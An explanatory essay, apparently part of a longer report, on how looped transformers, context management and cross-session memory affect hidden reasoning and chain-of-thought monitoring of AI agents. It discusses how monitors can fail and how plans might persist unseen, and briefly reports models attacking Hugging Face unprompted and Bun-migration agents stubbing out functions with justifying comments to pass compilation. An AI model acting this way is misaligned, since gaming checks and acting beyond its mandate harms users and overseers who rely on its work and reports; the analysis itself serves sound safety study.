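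Consider a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 numbers at each position and an input of 131,072 tokens. Under the formula in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, each layer costs

$$4 \times 12 + 17 + 17 = 82$$

steps, because 4,096 is $2^{12}$ and 131,072 is $2^{17}$. One pass through the model therefore has a depth of about 60 × 82 = 4,920. Repeating the whole pass $k$ times multiplies this by $k$. Repeating only part of the network multiplies only that part.

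| Design | Layers stored | Layers crossed per token | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60 | 60 | 4,920 |
| Half the layers, run twice | 30 | 60 | 4,920 |
| All layers run twice | 60 | 120 | 9,840 |
| Middle 40 layers run four times, the rest once | 60 | 180 | 14,760 |
| All layers run four times | 60 | 240 | 19,680 |
| All layers run 32 times | 60 | 1,920 | 157,440 |

Doubling the length of the text would add 60 steps to the first design, and doubling its width would add 240. A second loop adds 4,920. Four full loops take the model past 17,000 steps, the highest depth that Redwood Research found in any open model that reasons in text. Redwood estimates that depth in ordinary models doubles every three to four years, while a second loop achieves a doubling at once.

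The second row matters as much as the last, because a 30-layer model that runs its layers twice has the same depth as a 60-layer model that runs them once. We therefore can't conclude much from the use of loops without knowing how many there are and how many layers they replaced. The repeated version might even be slightly easier to understand, because sharing weights restricts what the second half of the computation can do.

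Looping does change who controls the depth, though. In an ordinary transformer every layer has its own weights, so the developer fixes the number of layers before training and cannot add more when the model is in use. In some looped models the number of loops is a setting in the serving software. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn mostly at around 32 loops and found that it could make good use of 64 afterwards. This weakens the reassurance of bounded computation in a way that the theorems do not capture, because the bound depends on both the architecture and a setting that the company can change without telling anyone. Redwood therefore suggests that the most important figure to track is the greatest depth a company uses in practice.

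The extra loops do not always help. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) includes a survey of the research that an AI model compiled for the essay's author, who had not read most of the papers. According to that survey, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that small looped models became unpredictable when they ran more loops than they had trained with. Plain versions got worse somewhere between three and six loops and failed at nine, while a stabilised version trained with up to twelve loops.

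### When loops share their stored attention

Multiplying by the number of loops gives the right depth only if the late loops of one token cannot feed the early loops of the next, which depends on how the software saves memory.

In a layer's attention step, each token produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value is the content they receive from it. The serving software stores these lists in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In an ordinary transformer, layer 40 of the new token reads only what layer 40 stored for earlier tokens. Information can move to later tokens or higher layers, but it cannot get from a high layer back to a low one unless the model writes it out as text. This is why the opaque depth of an ordinary model is about one forward pass, however long the text becomes.

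A looped layer produces new keys and values on every loop, so keeping all of them for ten loops takes ten times as much memory as for one. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory by using a limited number of slots. With five slots, the first five loops fill them, the sixth overwrites the first slot, the seventh overwrites the second, and so on.

In the next token's first loop, the model reads the first slot, which now holds the results of earlier tokens' sixth loop. Late thinking about one token thus reaches the early thinking about the next without going through text. The model works on that information for another five loops and stores the result in the same slot for later tokens to use. Each token lengthens the chain by about five loops, so after 1,000 tokens there could be around 5,000 loops in a row, whereas counting each token separately would give ten. Geiping and colleagues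 acknowledge that sharing slots makes the computation deeper than the number of loops per token.

A model built this way would still need to produce tokens, because each one provides the next stretch of computation. But its reasoning could continue in the stored numbers without appearing in the text. Under Redwood's rules, the whole chain would count, so the depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text, as it can with recurrent layers.

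None of this shows that Astra works this way, because OpenAI has not described how Astra stores its attention data. A developer could keep the depth bounded by giving every loop its own slots, which would use more memory.

### What OpenAI disclosed in September

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded a few hours after the story appeared. In a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and thought it was getting worse, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. As Hashim observes, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He argued that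 OpenAI had used it cautiously.

A computation graph is a map of which operation feeds into which, so its depth should be close to the measure in the previous section. Taken at face value, the figure is reassuring, because Astra would be no deeper than a model without loops that had deepened at the usual rate. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, and at Redwood's rate ordinary models would have become roughly twice as deep in that time. One guess, from the essay that reproduces Pachocki's statement, is that Astra runs three or four loops over a fairly shallow set of layers.

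However, GPT-4 is a closed model, and outsiders do not know its depth. Pachocki also did not compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the comparison that bears on Astra's monitorability. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, yet Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Nor did he say whether he was counting the steps behind a single token or the longest hidden path through a whole reply. Only a limit on the second would rule out the kind of cache sharing described above.

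One independent test gives some reason to ask whether Astra repeats layers. The tester generated long chains of small calculations, in which each line changes one of a few variables, and required the models to give the final value without writing any reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The tester then noticed that Astra was sometimes using statistical shortcuts to predict the answer, and built new versions of the task to block the obvious ones. Astra's lead shrank to roughly threefold. That is still more than doubling the depth would produce if the number of steps per layer were fixed. But better training can get more steps out of the same layers, as the star-graph experiments showed, so the result cannot distinguish a deeper model from a better trained one.

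On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and took this as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The theory of depth would predict the same limit.

The overview presents Astra as better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because the number of flags depends on what a monitor can detect as well as on what the model does. If the flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, a less informative one would also have led to fewer flags. OpenAI extended its monitoring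 for misbehaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and concluded that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its reasoning.

### The dispute over how much the loops matter

Some critics objected to the decision itself, whatever its effect on Astra. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless". He pointed to the July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened. So chains of thought are also useful for learning why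 a model took an action, even when it is too late to stop it.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, doubted that loops had much to do with the problem. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) leaves open whether looping is related to hidden reasoning at all. In a shorter piece, he argues that repeating layers adds computation before the next token, as any other layer does, and does not suppress the chain of thought. More loops might let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but he thinks OpenAI would get the same effect by making the model bigger, as in the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol.

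He is right about the mechanism, but adding loops is only partly comparable to increasing size. In the 60-layer example, doubling the width would roughly quadruple the number of weights in a typical layer and add 5% to the depth, whereas a second loop adds no weights and doubles the depth. Loops and size are quite different if the danger comes from long sequences of unwritten steps. They may be similar if it comes from how hard a problem the model can solve by any method without writing out its steps, since a larger model stores more knowledge and can do more in each layer.

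Redwood cautiously leans the other way. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, it calls the cause of Astra's lower monitorability unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. That is a weak claim, which Raschka could accept. They differ on how much of the change to attribute to architecture, and depth figures for Astra and Sol, calculated in the same way, would do much to answer that. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish such figures with outside verification.

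Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, was less concerned with Astra than with what would follow. "Even if OpenAI doesn't go further", he replied to Pachocki, "others might". He wanted Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Pachocki's figure does not address this concern, which does not depend on how deep Astra is. OpenAI's caution does not bind its competitors, and they could easily add loops.

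The evidence on whether others will go further is mixed. Raschka's piece discusses Astra alongside Nanbeige 4.2, another model that repeats its layers. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, uses a different mechanism that also gives it an unusually high depth per layer, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning. But the survey of looped models reports that loop counts fall as models get bigger. Huginn used about 32 loops, Ouro, from later in 2025, used four, and Loopie, the largest looped model in the survey, uses two. Older work found that extra computation was better used on more weights than on more loops. If that remains true at the scale of the leading models, cost will restrain developers even without a standard. However, the survey found no direct test at that scale, and this restraint would disappear if someone found a cheaper way to train deep loops.

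Loops may offer some reassurance, because they create new points at which to inspect a model's hidden states. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* decodes Huginn's hidden states both with the logit lens, which converts a state directly into the words it makes most likely, and by sending the state through the model's exit layers early. If a model has trained with varying numbers of loops, its state after each loop should already correspond to a possible next word. In an informal experiment on Ouro, that word was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens, so a monitor could concentrate on the few that changed. But each reading gives only one word, which is much less information than a paragraph of written reasoning, and a change from one word to another does not explain why the model's prediction changed.

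### OpenAI's study of four causes

Pachocki had promised to write about reasons for the decline other than architecture. His essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on 6 September, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI published a more systematic study on 10 November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, with Pachocki among the senior authors, examined the influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data generated by other models. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the study covers changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

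The team did not use monitorability itself as the outcome. It used two stand-ins, each of which captures one way that monitoring could fail. The first is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, since a model that can solve a problem silently has no need to write down its steps. The second is how much control a model has over the content of its chain of thought, since a model with more control could leave things out. Each of the four influences affected at least one of the two:

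| Influence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining, meaning lower perplexity | Improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes in architecture | Improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Model-generated training data | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The summary of the study gives the direction of these effects but not their sizes, so it does not settle the argument between Raschka and Redwood. It does support Raschka's claim that a better pretrained model does more reasoning internally even without loops, and Redwood's claim that architecture can contribute too. Pachocki's remark in September that the trend did not depend on architecture is true in a narrow sense, because three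 of the four influences would continue even if every developer stopped using loops. This does not show that architecture played a small part in Astra.

The effects of Astra's loops are especially hard to separate from those of better pretraining, because pretraining was improving at about the same time. On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's internal perplexity figures as part of a proposal for common limits on developers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main figures, which OpenAI measured on unseen material from its own codebase. On a logarithmic scale GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models have gone below 0.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. If better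 pretraining does improve silent reasoning, it may account for some of what critics blamed on Astra's loops. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

The two stand-ins are imperfect too, as Wang and colleagues note. Inc. Russia reports that in some separate tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading a monitor, so this control may matter less than it seems, at least so far. The magazine also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A company can therefore often regain some monitorability if it accepts the extra computing across millions of requests.

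Reinforcement learning and model-generated data are most relevant to learning from experience, because both train a model on what models do and write. The study suggests that such training can make the chain of thought less reassuring even when the number of layers stays the same. The model still has to write in order to reason at length, but it gains more control over what the text reveals. Loops affect whether the model has to write at all, and OpenAI could have added them to a model that learned only from human text. A model with many loops that also learned from experience would be subject to both effects.

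The system card for OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in November 2026 that the new model was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra on some tests, although it behaved about as well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI has no plan to reverse this trend and that monitoring the chain of thought has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The card's finding is narrower than his claim, since it concerns only some tests.

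## Context windows and the length of task an agent can carry

The context window limits how much of its written reasoning a model can use at once. This suggests a second reassurance, that an agent with a limited window can carry out only a limited plan. It might start on something harmful, but if the plan took weeks, it would lose track before finishing.

The idea that context windows limit the length of an agent's tasks began as a complaint about usefulness. Second Thoughts pointed out in a GPT-4-era essay that a model could add to its transcript but not edit it, and that the oldest tokens were dropped when the transcript was full. A novelist who spends two years on a book has to manage early memories so that the ending ties together, and Second Thoughts expected models to need a long-term memory built into the network before they could do such work. Agents have since finished projects far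 larger than their context windows without that kind of memory.

### Why windows are finite

Attention compares each token with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. An input of 128,000 tokens requires about 8 billion comparisons. An input of a million tokens is about eight times as long but requires about 500 billion, or 61 times as many. Every layer that attends to the whole text repeats these comparisons.

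Storage is the other constraint, because the KV cache grows with every token. In the 60-layer model with a width of 4,096 from the discussion of loops, each token takes about one megabyte if the keys and values are as wide as the rest of the model's data and each number takes two bytes. A single conversation then takes about 126 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens and nearly a terabyte at a million. Developers ease both constraints by storing narrower keys and values, or by having most layers attend only to recent tokens, as Gemma 3 does.

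Context windows have grown anyway, from GPT-4o's 128,000 tokens in 2024 to the million or more that developers now advertise. Beam AI, a software vendor, lists 1.05 million for GPT-6 Astra, though that figure is second-hand. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, so filling a window of that size once would cost about $10.50.

### What a window of a given length can compute

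Complexity theorists also measure how much memory a problem needs. Their standard model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time, and they measure its memory, or space, by the number of cells it uses. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that for any window length $s(n)$ at least as long as the input length $n$,

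$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)].$$

The left side is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fixed-size transformer can solve with a window of about $s(n)$ tokens. The right side is the class that a Turing machine can solve with about $s(n)$ cells. In both cases, "about" means up to a constant factor.

One half of the proof is easy, since a Turing machine can keep the latest $s(n)$ tokens on its tape, compute the transformer's next token, add it and erase the oldest. For the other half, Li and Wang built a one-layer transformer that simulates a Turing machine by using its window as a queue. At each step, attention fetches the oldest token in the window, the feed-forward part looks up what the simulated machine does when it reads that symbol, and the model writes the result as a new token at the end, after which the oldest token drops out. The machine's whole tape keeps passing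 through the window because the model copies each symbol forward before it disappears.

The theorem limits memory but not time, since Li and Wang let the model write for as long as it needs. A twenty-digit counter needs only twenty cells, yet it can run through $10^{20}$ values before it repeats. Similarly, a model with a modest window can follow a very long plan, even without files, if the current state of the task fits in the window.

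In the original construction, copying can make one step of the simulated machine take as many written tokens as the window holds. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this to roughly $s^c$ tokens, where $s$ is the window size and a large enough model can make $c$ as small as one likes. With a window of a million tokens and $c = 0.1$, that is about four tokens per step, ignoring constants. These transformers are built by hand, with a simplified attention that picks only the best match, and the proofs don't show that training would produce one.

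Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to reading such results as facts about a deployed model, because the theorem lets the window grow with the input, while a real model's window stays the same size. They ask instead what a fixed model can do together with the software that chooses what goes into its window, and find that the answer depends heavily on that software.

| How the software handles text beyond the window | Memory of the whole system |
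|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | A fixed amount, however long the input |
| Keeps a queue, with the model reading from the front and adding to the back | Proportional to the length of the input |
| Lets the model read and write outside storage | Unlimited, as in a Turing machine |

An agent that only summarises can't reliably check whether two arbitrarily long documents are identical, because its summary of the first has a fixed size. That size still allows an enormous number of different summaries, since the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. Cui and colleagues also note that if the software can run programs, the system can compute anything computable, whatever the model contributes. Most coding agents can run programs and write files, so although the window limits how much the model can consider at once, the agent can keep as much as the disk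 holds.

### One coding task across seven windows

Suppose a developer asks an agent with a 200,000-token window to replace an old payment library in a program of 300 files. If each file takes 4,000 tokens to read, edit and test, the job needs 1.2 million tokens, six times what the window holds. The work might go like this:

1. The agent reads its instructions and works through the first 45 files. Everything it reads and writes stays in the transcript.
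2. When the window is nearly full, the software starts a compaction. The model writes a few thousand tokens on the goal, the finished files, the problems so far and the next step, and the software discards the old transcript. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all have a command for this.
3. The agent also keeps a file of notes, with a list of finished files and a rule for rounding currency amounts. Compaction leaves this file alone, so the agent can reread the exact wording in any later window.
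4. A failed test produces a log of 100,000 tokens. The agent starts a sub-agent, another copy of the model with an empty window, and asks it in writing to find the cause. The sub-agent reads the log and returns one paragraph, and only that paragraph enters the main window.
5. After about seven windows, the agent finishes the last file.

Summaries lose detail, and the loss can be permanent. If the rounding rule were only in the transcript and the first summary left it out, the agent could get the remaining 255 files wrong without any sign that something was missing. Notes reduce this risk if the agent writes down the right things and rereads them.

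Only ordinary text passes from one context window to the next here. Under Redwood Research's rules, text summaries, text notes and messages between agents don't add to opaque serial depth, so the opaque serial depth of the whole job is no greater than that of one forward pass at the model's maximum length.

### Moving Bun to another language

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the largest well-documented example. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner created it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025, so this is an Anthropic employee's account of work with an unreleased Anthropic model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

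Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, written in the language Zig. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were crashing Bun. At roughly ten tokens a line, the code alone would fill a million-token context window five times.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a file called PORTING.md. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a second file. Every agent that translated code worked from these two files. After a trial on three files, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated the code, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

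None of the new code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The software wrote these to a file and divided them among the 64 copies. The agents then worked through Bun's tests, and within two days of the first full run the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner used about 50 of these automated workflows. He merged the result after 11 days, when the whole test suite passed on every platform. He reports 19 known regressions since then, all now fixed, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

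The models read 5.9 billion tokens of new input, wrote 690 million, and reread 72 billion from the cache, which was more than 90% of all the tokens. The total cost was about $165,000. The new input and output would fill about 6,600 windows of a million tokens each. Willison lists both Fable 5 and Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, rereading cost about $1 per million. Storing keys and values takes a lot of memory, but it lets an agent affordably consult its whole context at every step.

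The plan for the migration was partly in the shared files and lists of remaining errors, and Sumner supplied the rest. No copy of Claude held it. Sumner chose the stages, spent most of the 11 days watching the output, and changed the workflows when something went wrong. Early on, agents ran commands that undid one another's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments justifying the change. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

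The task was also unusually easy to divide. The old code specified what each new file should do, and more than a million automatic checks showed whether the result behaved the same way. The migration is good evidence that a finite context window doesn't prevent long work, but much weaker evidence that agents can carry out a long plan of their own without someone guiding them.

### The same games with different context management

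ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. To do well, an agent has to remember what it has learned over many moves. How much it can remember depends on the harness, the software that shows the model each position and carries out its moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared two harnesses with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official one deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, and it also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and compacted the record when it grew too long. With OpenAI's version, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. The window was about the same size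 in both, because OpenAI's limit was 175,000 tokens and the game grids use about one token per character, so the improvement came from what was in the window. OpenAI gives scores only for the two changes together. It credits retained reasoning with less thinking before each move and better learning over time, and compaction with a further rise in score and fewer written tokens. OpenAI had a commercial reason to recommend its own settings.

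ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on a non-public set of games. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own method, with retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
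| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With OpenAI's context management, Astra scored almost perfectly at every effort level and cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%.

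These are closed games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize warns against treating them as a measure of open-ended work. The comparison still matters for safety testing, because evaluators who ran Astra only in the Standard harness could conclude that it loses track of long tasks, while a customer with better software would see it finish nearly all of them. An estimate of the longest plan an agent can carry out is therefore valid only for the context management the evaluators used.

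### Recall inside long contexts

An agent can also lose track of information that is still in its window. Researchers call this context rot, and the usual explanation is that long inputs are hard in themselves. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested that explanation. Attention scores every earlier token for relevance and divides its weight among them, so the share that goes to the statement the model needs is

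$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}},$$

where $s^*$ is the score of that statement and the $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. Suppose the right statement scores 10 and a thousand irrelevant tokens score 0. The right statement still gets 96% of the weight. A single rival that also scores 10 cuts its share to 49%, and four such rivals cut it to 20%.

Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small models for the code. With neutral filler, a model with 1.5 billion weights answered at least 96% of the questions correctly in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of sentences in the same form, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in texts of 8,000 tokens or more. Sentences that gave a different code for the river caused most of the drop. Across the five models, the amount of attention remaining on the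 correct sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in errors, and text length for 2% to 8%. The evidence is a correlation on an artificial task, and no model in the main experiment had more than 3 billion weights.

If the finding holds for larger models, it is a problem for agents on long projects, because their transcripts fill up with outdated information that competes with the current version. A transcript may contain three versions of a file, or a report that a test failed when it has since passed. The finding would also help explain why compaction works so well, since a good summary keeps the current version and drops the old ones.

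Larger models also decline, by very different amounts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered a model's overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while the worst model lost 60.5%. Losses also varied by task. GPT-5.2 kept a score of 98 at learning from examples in its prompt, but its score for finding specific information fell from 88 to 47. Some of the losses may have occurred because the test software cut the middle out of any input too long for a model's window. At shorter lengths, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points in accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, though one of the 26 models it tested lost nothing.

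These tests came before Astra, and research designs can already handle much more text. *MSA* (2026) describes a model with a very large memory that attends only to the parts it selects as relevant. Its question-answering score fell by only 8.8% between 16,000 tokens and 100 million. Answering a question from one passage is easier than keeping a plan consistent across many, but the result suggests that neither memory size nor recall will remain a firm limit.

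### What still limits a plan, and who can read it

Context windows still limit how much an agent can consider at once. Long work that divides into parts, each with its own check, can continue for as long as someone pays for it. Work that depends on connecting details from distant windows is harder, because a summary or search brings back a detail only if something marks it as relevant. Second Thoughts gives the example of remembering, when arranging a repair technician's visit, that the last one had trouble parking. The limit hinders schemes that depend on such connections more than schemes that only take patience, such as copying a few confidential files each day, which would require remembering very little.

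Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 therefore depends less on the size of the window than on its other premise, that a plan can pass between windows only as text that somebody could read. That premise holds for the coding task above and for the Bun migration, but it depends on how developers build the software. Cui and colleagues list compaction methods that turn old text into the model's internal numbers instead of words. Under Redwood's rules, a chain of such compactions would count towards opaque serial depth, so hidden reasoning could grow with every window. A developer might adopt such a method just to save tokens. Weight updates during the task would also let a plan pass between windows without being written as text.

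Even a plain-text summary shows only what the model put into it. Anthropic's argument concerns a harmful goal that arises in one context window and carries over to the next only if the model writes it down, whereas a harmful tendency in the weights persists without a note. Each new window starts with the same model and much the same files, so the model may reach the same conclusion again.

Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are readable but somewhat hard to follow. ARC Prize found that the model had developed its own shorthand for the games, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Someone who knows the game can work out that these are changes to coloured mechanisms in a fixed order, but a monitor reading thousands of such notes from unfamiliar tasks would have a harder time. In the Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize couldn't see the retained reasoning at all. OpenAI describes what its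 models retain as private reasoning messages and summaries, which suggests that it is text the company could read but its customers could not.

The amount of text is also a problem. The agents in the Bun migration wrote 690 million tokens, which would take one person roughly 17 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Sumner read the shared guides and samples of the code, and left line-by-line checking to other copies of Claude. Separate context windows helped because the reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and so were less likely to accept a bad justification. But all the copies had the same weights, so a fault common to them could go unnoticed. The same notes can also persist into other sessions, where nobody may be looking for them.

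Learning from experience could change the text that passes between context windows, though not the size of the windows, which depends on architecture and cost. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, just as it deploys them, so reinforcement learning on long tasks can put the same pressure on summaries as on chains of thought, favouring whatever text helps the model finish the task in the next window. Researchers could check for this by applying the paraphrase test to the summary at each compaction.

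## Agents that remember between sessions

When sessions are stateless, a model's first 999 conversations can't affect its thousandth. A plan the model forms in one conversation ends there unless the model leaves a note where a later session will find it. Statelessness also makes tests informative, because a tester's session and a customer's session start from the same point.

If a model does something harmful in one session out of 1,000, a tester who runs 3,000 separate sessions has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rate will be the same a year later if people use the model the same way. A test of 10,000 sessions would probably miss a fault that appears once in 100,000. A service with a million sessions a day would have about ten cases of that fault daily, but each would end when its session did. If the sessions shared a memory, one of those ten might write a note that thousands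 of later sessions read, and the fault could become common.

Memory also multiplies the number of systems that need testing. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a user can combine in about a billion ways, and a tester can try only a few of them. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece without experiments, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) therefore argue that safety tests should follow whole courses of interaction instead of single answers. They worry that a system may store something from a passing exchange and later treat it as established knowledge, making the memory "silently authoritative".

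Programmers who call a model directly still get stateless sessions by default, as in the exchange with Claude Opus 5.5 described at the start. Most people use finished products instead, and ChatGPT and Claude both began to keep information across sessions between 2024 and 2025.

### How ChatGPT and Claude came to remember

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users in February 2024, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and by September both free and paying users had it. Willison explained the mechanism in a post of the same name. At the start of each conversation, the software gave the model a description of a tool called "bio". When the model sent a message to that tool, the software saved the message and included it in the text the model read at the start of later conversations.

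In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and the model saves the fact. When the user later asks for help with a birthday card, the model suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. Its weights haven't changed. It seems to remember because the software has added the saved note, a sentence or two long, to the context before the user's request.

On 10 April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, as well as the saved notes. Plus and Pro subscribers got this first, and on 3 June free users got a lighter version that covered recent conversations. Willison noted that ChatGPT could now behave as if it recalled earlier conversations, and so would keep adapting to each user.

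OpenAI gave few technical details, so outsiders had to infer how ChatGPT remembered earlier sessions. In the discussion under Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), one participant observed that ChatGPT either knew a detail from another session or didn't, and seemed to draw on only a few sessions at a time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most intellectual work about as well as people.) That pattern suggests retrieval, in which software searches the stored text for relevant passages and adds them to the context. Training the model on the chats would probably have produced vaguer recall of all of them. Another participant pointed out that a separately trained model for each user would be costly to run, because the company could no longer send a request to whichever machine was idle.

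ChatGPT's memory now depends heavily on a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that builds memories from users' chats, including details they mentioned in passing and never asked ChatGPT to keep. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a more capable system based on dreaming, with a page where users can review a summary of what ChatGPT knows about them. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in the company's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. These results measure how useful the memory is, not its effect on the model's safety.

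Anthropic added memory to Claude in stages:

- **August 2025.** Claude could look up past chats, but only when the user asked, as Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* explained.
- **September 2025.** Claude began to remember a user's preferences and projects without prompting, at first only for the business plans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025).
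- **October 2025.** Subscribers to the individual plans, Pro and Max, got the same feature, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025).

Claude's memory is now on by default for individual users, including those on the free plan. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two versions. The older one summarised a user's chats every 24 hours and supplied the summary to each new conversation. The newer one saves separate topics during the chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation already has the new date. Claude Cowork, an agent to which users hand over whole tasks, uses and adds to the same memory when it runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says that memory turns Claude from "a stateless chat interface" into a collaborator that builds up understanding.

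Memory matters more when an agent can start work without anyone opening a session. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, since 25 August 2026 Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set up tasks that start when an email arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. Actions that need approval wait for the user. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's computer, keeps its notes there in ordinary text files, and starts up on a timer to check for anything to do. The company that hosts the underlying model sees any notes the agent sends with its requests, but it doesn't control the files.

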